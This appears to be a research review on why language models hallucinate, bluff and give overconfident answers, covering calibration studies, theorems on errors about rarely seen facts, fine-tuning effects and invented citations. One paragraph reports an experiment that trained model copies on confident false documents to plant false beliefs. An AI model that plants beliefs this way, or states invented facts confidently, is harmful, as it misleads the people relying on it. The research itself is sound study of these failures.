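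GPT-4o also showed near-constant confidence on questions from China's nurse licensing exam. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) reports that the model gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 98% of its answers, including 94% of its wrong ones.

Psychologists have similarly explained the hard-easy effect in people as a statistical by-product of confidence being a noisy guide to accuracy. If so, it may not be a habit that a model could pick up from text. Models could still be copying people, since a model that repeated popular percentages regardless of the question would also express similar confidence on easy and hard questions. But so would a model that had no good way to estimate its chance of being right.

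Xu and colleagues compared three models from 2024 with Moore and Healy's human data, using science questions from high-school to doctoral level. The models erred in the same direction as people but responded less to difficulty. The size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4o answered 100 SimpleQA questions and stated its confidence with each answer, its confidence averaged 87%, but it got 31% right. When it estimated its score before answering, it predicted 25% and then got 36% right. Telling the models to be experts also raised their confidence, with little effect on accuracy. A model's overconfidence is evidently not a fixed amount inherited from its corpus.

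### Rounding, and errors on the same questions

Models round their confidence figures as people do, and this resemblance is more telling because a weak confidence signal does not produce rounding by itself. A calculated probability should be no more likely to be 85% than 83%. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. Fewer than 1% of the internal probabilities that Michael and colleagues could check were multiples of five. On medical questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. The internal probabilities were more informative and tended to be higher for correct answers.

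Models probably learn to round percentages from human text, where percentages cluster at round numbers. But careful people round too, so a model can learn this convention without learning to overclaim.

It would be more relevant if models and people were overconfident about the same questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) could check this in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* because they gave people and chatbots the same tasks. In five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, participants and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches depicted, and answered questions about obscure trivia and life at an unnamed university.

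On the sketches, ChatGPT's overconfidence closely matched people's from item to item (correlation 0.91). On the university questions, the correlations between people and the four chatbots ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. On the trivia questions they were close to zero (0.01 to 0.11), although most pairs of chatbots still resembled each other.

All of this could be because people and chatbots find the same items hard. If confidence doesn't vary between items, overconfidence on an item is a constant minus accuracy, so any two groups that find the same items hard will be overconfident about the same items. People and chatbots did find many of the same sketches and university questions hard, but on the trivia questions, people's accuracy was unrelated to chatbots' accuracy. A fairer test would compare confidence after controlling for accuracy.

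The trivia results hint at what that test might show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be more confident on the questions people were more confident about (a correlation of 0.46), even though the model and the people did not get the same questions right. The model may have learned from people's writing which questions seem easy. However, there were only 22 questions, and the correlation was below 0.2 for ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

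### Estimates before and after a task

In the last three studies, everyone predicted their score before the main task and estimated it again afterwards, without being told which answers were right. Each cell below gives the average number right, the prediction and the later estimate.

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 / 13.1 / 12.9 | 11.5 / 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 / 16.7 |
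| ChatGPT | 12.5 / 13.2 / 16.1 | 13.8 / 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 / 22.7 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9 / 10.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 / 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 16.2 / 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 / 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 13.2 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 / 18.0 / 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after every task, while ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs. Lowering their estimates made people more accurate on the sketches and the university questions. On the trivia questions, though, their prediction had been about right, and afterwards they thought they had done worse than they would have by flipping a coin. Gemini recognised about one sketch out of twenty, then estimated that it had recognised fourteen.

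Claude Haiku lowered its estimate in both studies that included it and ended up closer to its real score. The university's announcement of the results, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, therefore goes too far in saying that only the people appeared able to adjust.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how a task felt, such as whether an answer came to mind easily, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on. They think models may be repeating confidence judgments from their training text, but warn that similar results need not come from similar processes. The before-and-after results are mild evidence against the idea that models repeat these judgments. People presumably write a lot about exams that went worse than they expected, so a model that copied them should have lowered its estimates too. All these chatbots are now old, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which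 answered the university questions, was among the reasoning models that did best in LifeEval. Its estimate after answering was further from its real score than its prediction had been.

### How wrong answers are worded

Few users ask for a percentage, and they usually see the wording of the answer instead. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined that wording in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete ("Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?") and one that left out what the question was about ("Of which tribe was this chief?").

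The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest. Their answers were wrong 39% of the time on complete questions and 52% of the time on incomplete ones. The models mentioned that something was missing or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but hedging was little help in spotting errors. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the wrong one was more hedged 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Only 2% of wrong answers used boosters such as "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements.

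Both raters had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers changed 247 labels after scoring. They also had to score the hedging a second time. Some answers classed as unhedged contain mild hedges, such as "likely". The instructions were to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

The study included no people, which is its main gap on the question of inheritance. Someone who heard "Of which tribe was this chief?" in conversation would almost certainly ask "Which chief?", though a student in a written exam might guess. Sadi and colleagues point out that the incentive explanation predicts that models will guess without a warning, but they did not test why the models did so.

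### Questions about things that don't exist

Many people claim to know some of the invented items on over-claiming questionnaires, but GPT-3.5 didn't overclaim at all when tested with one. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave it the questionnaire by Paulhus and colleagues, hoping to measure hallucination, but dropped the questionnaire after the model got a perfect score twice. In ordinary use, though, GPT-3.5 often made things up.

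Newer tests suggest that the form of the question matters. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that never appeared in a corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens. They asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or where it happened. They counted any answer that supplied information as a hallucination.

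Six widely used small models failed on 16% of questions that asked directly whether something exists and 33% of questions that asked what it means. The gap was often larger in other models. For invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6% of existence questions and 42% of meaning questions, and gpt-oss-20b on its lowest reasoning setting failed on 4% and 55%. When asked where the Delta Air train crash took place, Gemma 3 12B said North Tarrytown, New York.

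A familiarity rating is closer to the direct question, which may be why GPT-3.5 did so well. So models seem to do fairly well on familiarity ratings, where people overclaim, and to fail when a user's question implies that something made-up is real. *HalluLens* (2025) includes a similar test with prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica."

Jung and Gonen also found that the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.78) but only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). This fits the missing-knowledge explanation, since a model that has barely seen a term is much like one that has never seen it. Some of the models that declined most often on invented concepts also declined more often on common real ones. In the over-claiming questionnaire's terms, part of their good performance came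 from low bias rather than high accuracy.

Models also differ much more than one would expect if web text determined how often they bluff. Arena, which ranks AI models, published results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Across 88 model set-ups, the share of questions that models clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, while GPT-4o rejected 12% and GPT-5.4 rejected 48%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges. Still, developers presumably train on much the same web text, so differences this large probably come mostly from post-training.

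Unlike these comparisons, the experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) changed what a model had read. The researchers trained 25 copies of a model, each on confident documents about a different false fact. To test whether the copies could tell real things from invented ones, they used prompts such as "Is X real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The average probability of "real" was 0.94 higher for real things than for invented ones before this training, and 0.62 higher afterwards. The copies still recognised real things, but the gap shrank because the probability of "real" for invented things rose from almost nothing to about a third.

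This is better evidence for the copying explanation than the hard-easy effect is, because the researchers controlled the text. It shows that confident writing about nonexistent things can make a model more likely to accept that other nonexistent things are real. But the copies received such writing in a higher concentration than ordinary web text may contain, and the experiment measured whether they accepted that something exists, not whether they would invent details about it.

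## Why text by honest experts can still teach a model to bluff

The missing-knowledge explanation doesn't depend on writers being careless or boastful. Suppose a local newspaper reporter phones a family to check a date of birth for an obituary. The paper then prints "Margaret Hale was born on 12 May 1941." The sentence is true, and the reporter had good reason to write it without a hedge. But the obituary doesn't mention the phone call, so a model trained on thousands of obituaries like this one learns from the sentences with no record of the checking behind them.

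If a person's date of birth appears nowhere in the corpus, the model has learned how to write a sentence that states a birth date but hasn't learned that person's date.

Admissions of ignorance in the corpus don't stop a model from learning to bluff. When someone on a family-history forum writes "I don't know when she was born", the model may have seen the date in a parish register elsewhere in the corpus. A biographer may also confidently give a date that the model has no information about. By predicting "I don't know", a model learns which questions people couldn't answer, and these differ from the questions it can't answer itself. The two sets overlap, because people also know less about obscure subjects, but the overlap probably doesn't help much, since most writing about an obscure person comes from somebody who knew them.

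### A calibrated guess that comes out as a flat falsehood

Suppose a base model has to continue the sentence "Tom Hale's birthday is", and the corpus never mentions Tom Hale. The pretraining penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, its penalty is −ln(1/365), or 5.90, whatever the true date. If it gives 90% to 3 July and divides the rest equally, its penalty is 0.11 when 3 July is right and 8.20 when it is wrong. Since 3 July is wrong 364 times out of 365, the average penalty is 8.18. Pretraining therefore discourages the model from favouring one date without grounds.

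The resulting model is well calibrated internally and gives each date a probability of about 0.27%. The software then picks one date at random, and the user reads "Tom Hale's birthday is 3 July", which has a 99.7% chance of being false. Always choosing the most probable date would not help, since the model would then repeat one date that is almost certainly wrong. The wording doesn't show the low probability because people who write down birthdays don't state probabilities. Kalai and colleagues give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of how unnatural that would sound.

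Now suppose that one in ten sentences of this kind in the corpus admits that the writer doesn't know the date. A calibrated model will make the same admission 10% of the time and give a date the other 90%, so about 90% of its responses will still be false. The admissions help only by making the model give fewer dates, and how many fewer depends on how often the writers didn't know.

### The theorem for base models

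Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which seems easier than writing one. In their Is-It-Valid problem, half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is easy to reject because spelling follows patterns. "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is hard to judge without knowing his birthday, because nothing else about the sentence is wrong.

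Any language model can attempt this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above a threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem links mistakes on this task to errors in what the model writes:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

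| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\text{err}$ | The probability that a statement the model generates is an error |
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | The share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges under the threshold rule |
| $\lvert\mathcal{V}\rvert$, $\lvert\mathcal{E}\rvert$ | The numbers of plausible statements that are valid and that are errors |
| $\delta$ | The gap between how often the model writes statements that it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source of its training text |

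For Tom Hale's birthday, there is one valid statement and there are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all, including the true one. It is wrong only on the valid statement, which makes up half the items, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which agrees with the direct calculation.

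The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will also write it fairly often. A calibrated model has to write the rejected statements, which fall below the threshold, about as often as they occur in the source. Few of these statements are valid, and each has a low probability, so most of what the model writes from this group is false.

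A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it then predicts its training text very badly. Suppose the source gives a date nine times out of ten and admits ignorance the other time. The model writes "I don't know" every time and gives no probability to the dates that usually come next. That makes $\delta$ 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which pushes the lower bound on errors below zero, so the model is not a counterexample to the bound. A model that only repeats whole training documents also makes no errors if the documents are true, but it gives no probability to any new document. Pretraining would move a model away from both behaviors.

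The argument therefore depends on $\delta$ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that if it isn't, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training should reduce the gap. There is also some direct evidence from GPT-4, which OpenAI reported in 2023 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

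### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues can also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something not already in the sample. The estimate is the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements. Four celebrities account for 800 of them, and the other 200 are about people whose birthdays appear once each. Because 20% of the statements are about people whose birthdays appear once, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. If users ask about people as often as the source mentions them, the model will have no date for about a fifth of the questions, and nearly all its answers to those will be wrong. This is why Kalai and colleagues expect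 base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once.

The predicted errors would be about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. The model in the example could still remember all 200 of the once-seen dates perfectly. Those dates only help to estimate how often the missing people come up. The 20% is also a share of statements rather than of people, since 98% of the 204 people in the example appear once.

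In full, the bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the once-seen share, $N$ is the number of training examples and $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With only 1,000 examples, the last term is greater than 1 and the bound tells us nothing. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, a million birthday examples guarantee an error rate of about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee 18%. The simple rule of "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large corpora.

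No training method can avoid this bound while keeping $\delta$ small. The theorem treats each birthday as a random choice unrelated to anything else in the corpus. For people who don't appear there, the true dates might as well be chosen after training, so nothing the model learned could have depended on them. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that makes hardly more errors than the bound requires. It memorises every birthday in the corpus. For everyone else, it admits ignorance exactly as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random.

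Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in any large corpus, so the share seen only once is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble the ones in the training text. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Their assumption that facts are random is more favourable to their conclusion, because many real facts are partly predictable. For instance, a model can sometimes correctly guess a birthplace it never saw from a surname, or a degree from a job title. Almost nothing predicts a person's birthday, so birthdays are close to the worst case.

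Kalai and colleagues' result applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text in a corpus, so it doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. They make this point in reply to the objection that bluffing is just a quirk of autocomplete, in which a model begins a sentence that it can't finish truthfully. They also point out that people produce one word at a time.

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, errors are inevitable only for base models, and later training could remove them, although tests that reward guessing make this harder.

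It is also unclear how much the result has to do with calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, revisit a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that left out questions and admissions of ignorance. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that weren't in its training text. If the training text is all true, a model that produces a falsehood must be innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will also almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Without an added assumption about probabilities, the 2024 theorem left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show without that assumption that more text alone won't eliminate it in a model that innovates.

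The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for most of what a model writes. If a corpus includes the fact that Margaret Hale was born in 1941, a model can safely write that she was a child in 1950, even if that statement is missing from the corpus.

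Missing knowledge also can't account for every confident error. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The question contained the information needed to answer it, so the first model's problem was how it processed the word. Kalai and colleagues also concede that models often invent references, even though published references tend to appear several times in a corpus. The once-seen rule doesn't explain these errors.

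Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a model might have to say whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. Error rates on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that very common associations, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, override the details of the question. If so, honest text could also lead a model to false answers because people mention some things so often, even when the model has learned the relevant facts.

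### A test with training data that is entirely true

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen rule on data without errors. They took true facts about films from the database IMDb and wrote each one as a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 of these lists and had each model generate 10,000 more. They could vary the once-seen share from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated.

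As the once-seen share rose over that range, the share of false lists rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models' training data contained no falsehoods, guesses or hedges, so copying can't explain the false lists. The increase was about half as steep as the simple rule suggests. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the bound, because miscalibration also rose with the once-seen share.

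Bigram models are much simpler than modern language models. Some of their errors must come from their very short memory, because an actor's co-star is often not enough to identify the film. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but showed the same relationship. They also found a positive relationship when they fine-tuned language models on biographies. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, reviewed it for publication.

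Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5% of it. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The result fits Das and Srivastava's argument, because repetition shifts probability towards statements in the training data, so the model generates fewer new ones. It also suggests that the usual practice of removing duplicates from a corpus may increase hallucination.

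### Fine-tuning on true facts that a model doesn't know

If a model learns to bluff from true statements that go beyond its knowledge, training it on more of them should make it bluff more. Researchers had suspected for some years that fine-tuning had this effect. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a base version of PaLM 2, an older Google model.

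The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, each time taking its most probable answer and sixteen randomly sampled ones. If none of these was right, they classed the fact as unknown. For instance, when asked where Benedict is located, the model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with correct answers, keeping the size of the set constant and varying the share of unknown facts.

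The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when its scores were best, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they did no harm. After fifty passes it had learned all of them, and it did worse on test questions about other facts. This formula summarises the results:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

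Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. A model that fully learns a set of known facts should reach about 44% accuracy, compared with about 29% for a set of unknown facts. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on facts that the original model reliably got right. After fifty passes through unknown facts alone, the model answered 56% of those questions correctly, compared with 96% at the earlier stopping point.

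All the training answers were true, so this is good evidence that correct text can make a model less accurate, but it is weaker evidence about bluffing. Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination. The errors may mean that the model learned to answer without grounds, or that the new facts disrupted its memory of old ones. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, such as facts about a different type of relationship. This favours a change in general behaviour over interference between closely related facts, but the drop on those questions was less than half as large.

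Another 2024 study, by Kang and colleagues, looked more directly at what models learn to do when they lack an answer. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models respond to questions they can't answer by imitating the responses to fine-tuning examples that were unknown to them. The model will presumably give specific, confident answers if those responses did, and admit ignorance if they did that instead. Whether "I don't know" is useful training text could therefore depend on whether the model has already learned the fact.

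### Verified text compared with familiar text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a test of whether it matters more that training text is true or that it matches what the model has already learned. The researchers fine-tuned three small chat models from 2023 and 2024 to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia, which they treated as correct. The models wrote the rest, covering the same subjects but making many mistakes.

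The researchers split the text into single claims and tried different ways of choosing which to keep. One method kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity while processing a claim to predict whether the claim is true. The paper describes the claims selected by the probe as what the model "believes". A third method kept claims at random. The researchers then joined the remaining claims into new training text. If no claims remained, they used a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person. They kept the number of claims about each subject the same in every version, because shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

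This table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported when the models wrote biographies of 932 new people:

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia, claims chosen by the probe | 66.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
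| Model's own text, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

(For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

Wikipedia's text was the most accurate but far from the most useful. For two of the three models, it helped less than a random selection of the model's own claims, errors included. On plot summaries, training on Wikipedia made Gemma and Llama 2 less accurate than they had been without fine-tuning, with Llama 2 falling from 47% to 26%. Medical terms were a partial exception, since Wikipedia's text helped Mistral and Llama 2 more than the random selection did.

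Mistral declined to answer 27% of the time after training on Wikipedia and 29% of the time after training on its own text, with claims selected by the probe, so more frequent refusals don't explain its results on biographies. The researchers think Wikipedia's text did worse because it contained claims unfamiliar to the models, which encouraged them to make claims about unfamiliar people. In support, they found that using the probe to select claims generally helped most with rarer subjects. They estimated rarity from a public corpus because the models' developers hadn't released theirs.

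Part of the improvement came from writing less. The original Mistral model made an average of 63 claims per biography, while the fine-tuned versions made 10 to 13. Even random selection raised its accuracy from 30% to 53%. The claims that only the probe accepted were also less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported, so the models may have learned to make vaguer statements that are easier to get right. The probe also wasn't independent of Wikipedia, because the researchers used Wikipedia articles about a separate group of people to train it.

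### Predictions for a perfectly honest corpus

If the missing-knowledge explanation is right, a base model trained only on true statements, each hedged exactly as much as the evidence requires, should not repeat popular myths but would still bluff about people like Tom Hale.

Cleaning the corpus could slightly raise a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which depends on how many of those facts appear only once. Removing false statements doesn't make the true ones appear more often, and if the cleaning also removed repeated passages, more facts would appear only once.

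Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text would help a little, in proportion to how often writers made them. It would help more if the admissions matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge. The fine-tuning studies suggest that this match matters a great deal, although they tested models that had already been pretrained. Nobody can write such text in advance, because a model's gaps depend on its training. Developers would have to test a partly trained model to find out what it doesn't know, then write the admissions for that model.

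To compare this explanation fairly with copying, researchers would need to pretrain one model on honest text and another on text with the same facts, repeated equally often, plus bluffs about other subjects, then ask both base models about people who appear in neither corpus. The model trained on honest text should admit ignorance far more often if copying is the main cause, while both models should give a date if the main cause is missing knowledge.

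## Where invented citations come from

Citations are useful for comparing the four explanations because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. Researchers have also been counting people's citation errors since the 1980s, so models' errors can be compared with human ones.

### What people get wrong

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical writing with the sources they cited. They found that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way, and about half of these errors were serious. One serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited a source which never mentions the syndrome. A typical smaller error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has hardly changed since the 1980s.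 Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had estimated a rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, but the same studies give 17.0% under the newer way of counting.

These figures leave out slips in bibliographic details, such as a wrong page number or a misspelled name, where the cited work usually exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University made this point in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. In 2026, The Lancet published an audit he led of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023, or roughly one in 125,000 references, since the papers average about fifty references each.

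The publisher Elsevier made up the best-known phantom reference from before chatbots, a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format references. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reported almost 400 citations of it, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reported more than 500. Careless writing and checking, and possibly a software fault, had left the sample in real papers. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) also traced some suspicious references to errors in researchers' bibliography software.

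A model that copied people's citation habits would therefore often misreport real works and almost never make one up.

### What models get wrong

Language models often invent citations. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases, and 43% named a real one. The models declined to answer in fewer than 2% of cases. The five models from 2026 did better but still invented a paper 35% of the time.

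Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the author list was right only 52% of the time, while the journal and year were right more than 95% of the time. When the author list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others.

The test was unusually hard in that the missing reference in 50 of the 69 passages had itself been invented, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. Topaz and colleagues checked whether differences in the mix of passages affected their results, but the check kept the same 50-to-19 ratio, so it doesn't show how the models did on the other 19 passages alone.

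Those 50 passages also tested for direct copying, and the models hardly ever repeated the invented reference that had appeared in print. Their titles had little in common with the published inventions, and their identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Some of the models probably never saw the published versions, which are recent.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, since researchers normally have the paper or a database at hand and these models had to work from memory. People writing a reference list from memory would make many more mistakes than appear in published papers, though presumably most of them would leave gaps where they couldn't remember.

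### How a model puts a reference together

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", a 2010 marketing journal article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. The paper doesn't exist, but Niimi traced two of the authors, the opening of the title and the journal to separate real publications.

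A model writes a reference from left to right, and each part affects what is likely to come next. If *a* stands for the authors, *t* for the title, *j* for the journal and *y* for the year, the probability of the whole reference is

$$P(a, t, j, y) = P(a)\,P(t \mid a)\,P(j \mid a, t)\,P(y \mid a, t, j)$$

where $P(t \mid a)$ means the probability of the title given the authors, and so on. For a famous paper, each part nearly determines the next. Once the model has written the authors, it might give the true title a probability of 95%.

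If the model has named some authors who work on customer data but has no particular paper to recall, it guesses the title, as it would an unknown birthday, but from thousands of titles that would suit those authors. The journal is easier to guess because only a few publish on the subject, and the model may give one of them a high probability. Each part of the finished reference fits the parts before it, although the model never had a record of a paper that combined them.

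Writers also have no customary way to express doubt in a reference list. A researcher who half remembers a paper might tell a colleague that somebody in Leiden wrote about this around 2010, but before publishing, the researcher either finds the paper or leaves it out. A corpus therefore contains many complete references and very few marked as uncertain.

In Niimi's main test, GPT-4.1 had to supply 100 references on twenty computer science topics and could leave any field empty if it was unsure. Of these, 15 were entirely right, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. One invented reference has no volume or page numbers but gives four authors, a title, a journal and a year. The model could leave a page number empty if it was uncertain, but the format had no field for indicating that the paper itself might not exist.

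A model can invent citations even when the user supplies an exact identifier. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed ID numbers into formatted references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so references were missing from public databases. A PubMed number gives almost no clue to a paper's authors or title, so a model that doesn't look up the number has to guess.

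### Well-known and obscure works

In Niimi's test, the details of real papers were more accurate when the papers had more citations (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy began to improve noticeably at about 90 citations and was nearly perfect for some papers with 1,250 or more. Models got titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but they mostly got co-authors and journal names right only above about 1,000 citations. This is probably because people who discuss a paper online mention its title and first author, and leave the rest to the reference list. That would also explain why the models that Topaz and colleagues tested made up so many co-authors.

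Kalai and colleagues' once-seen rule can't explain invented references, because most references appear several times in a corpus. Niimi's results suggest that a model can fail to learn a reference even when it appears that often. If citation counts roughly track how often a reference appears in the corpus, GPT-4.1 may have needed hundreds of appearances to reproduce one in full.

An invented paper has no citations, so Niimi's correlation can't show whether models invent less when the subject is well known. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) comes closer to testing this by asking ten mostly small models for either "seminal" or "recent" papers on about a hundred topics. By a strict standard, 55% of the "seminal" references and 74% of the "recent" ones failed to match a real work, and all ten models did worse on recent papers. Some of the recent papers may have appeared after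 the models' training data ended. Naser also cites a 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

The direction of Naser's result is more reliable than the percentages. Across the whole study, including prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from, between 11% (GPT-5 mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of references were unmatched. A looser standard lowered the range to 9–24%. These lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because an automated web search found that 71 of 75 borderline references were real.

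### Models that can search the web

If missing knowledge is the main cause, web access should reduce invented citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten systems with web search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. A research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave an average of 113 addresses per question, had the highest.

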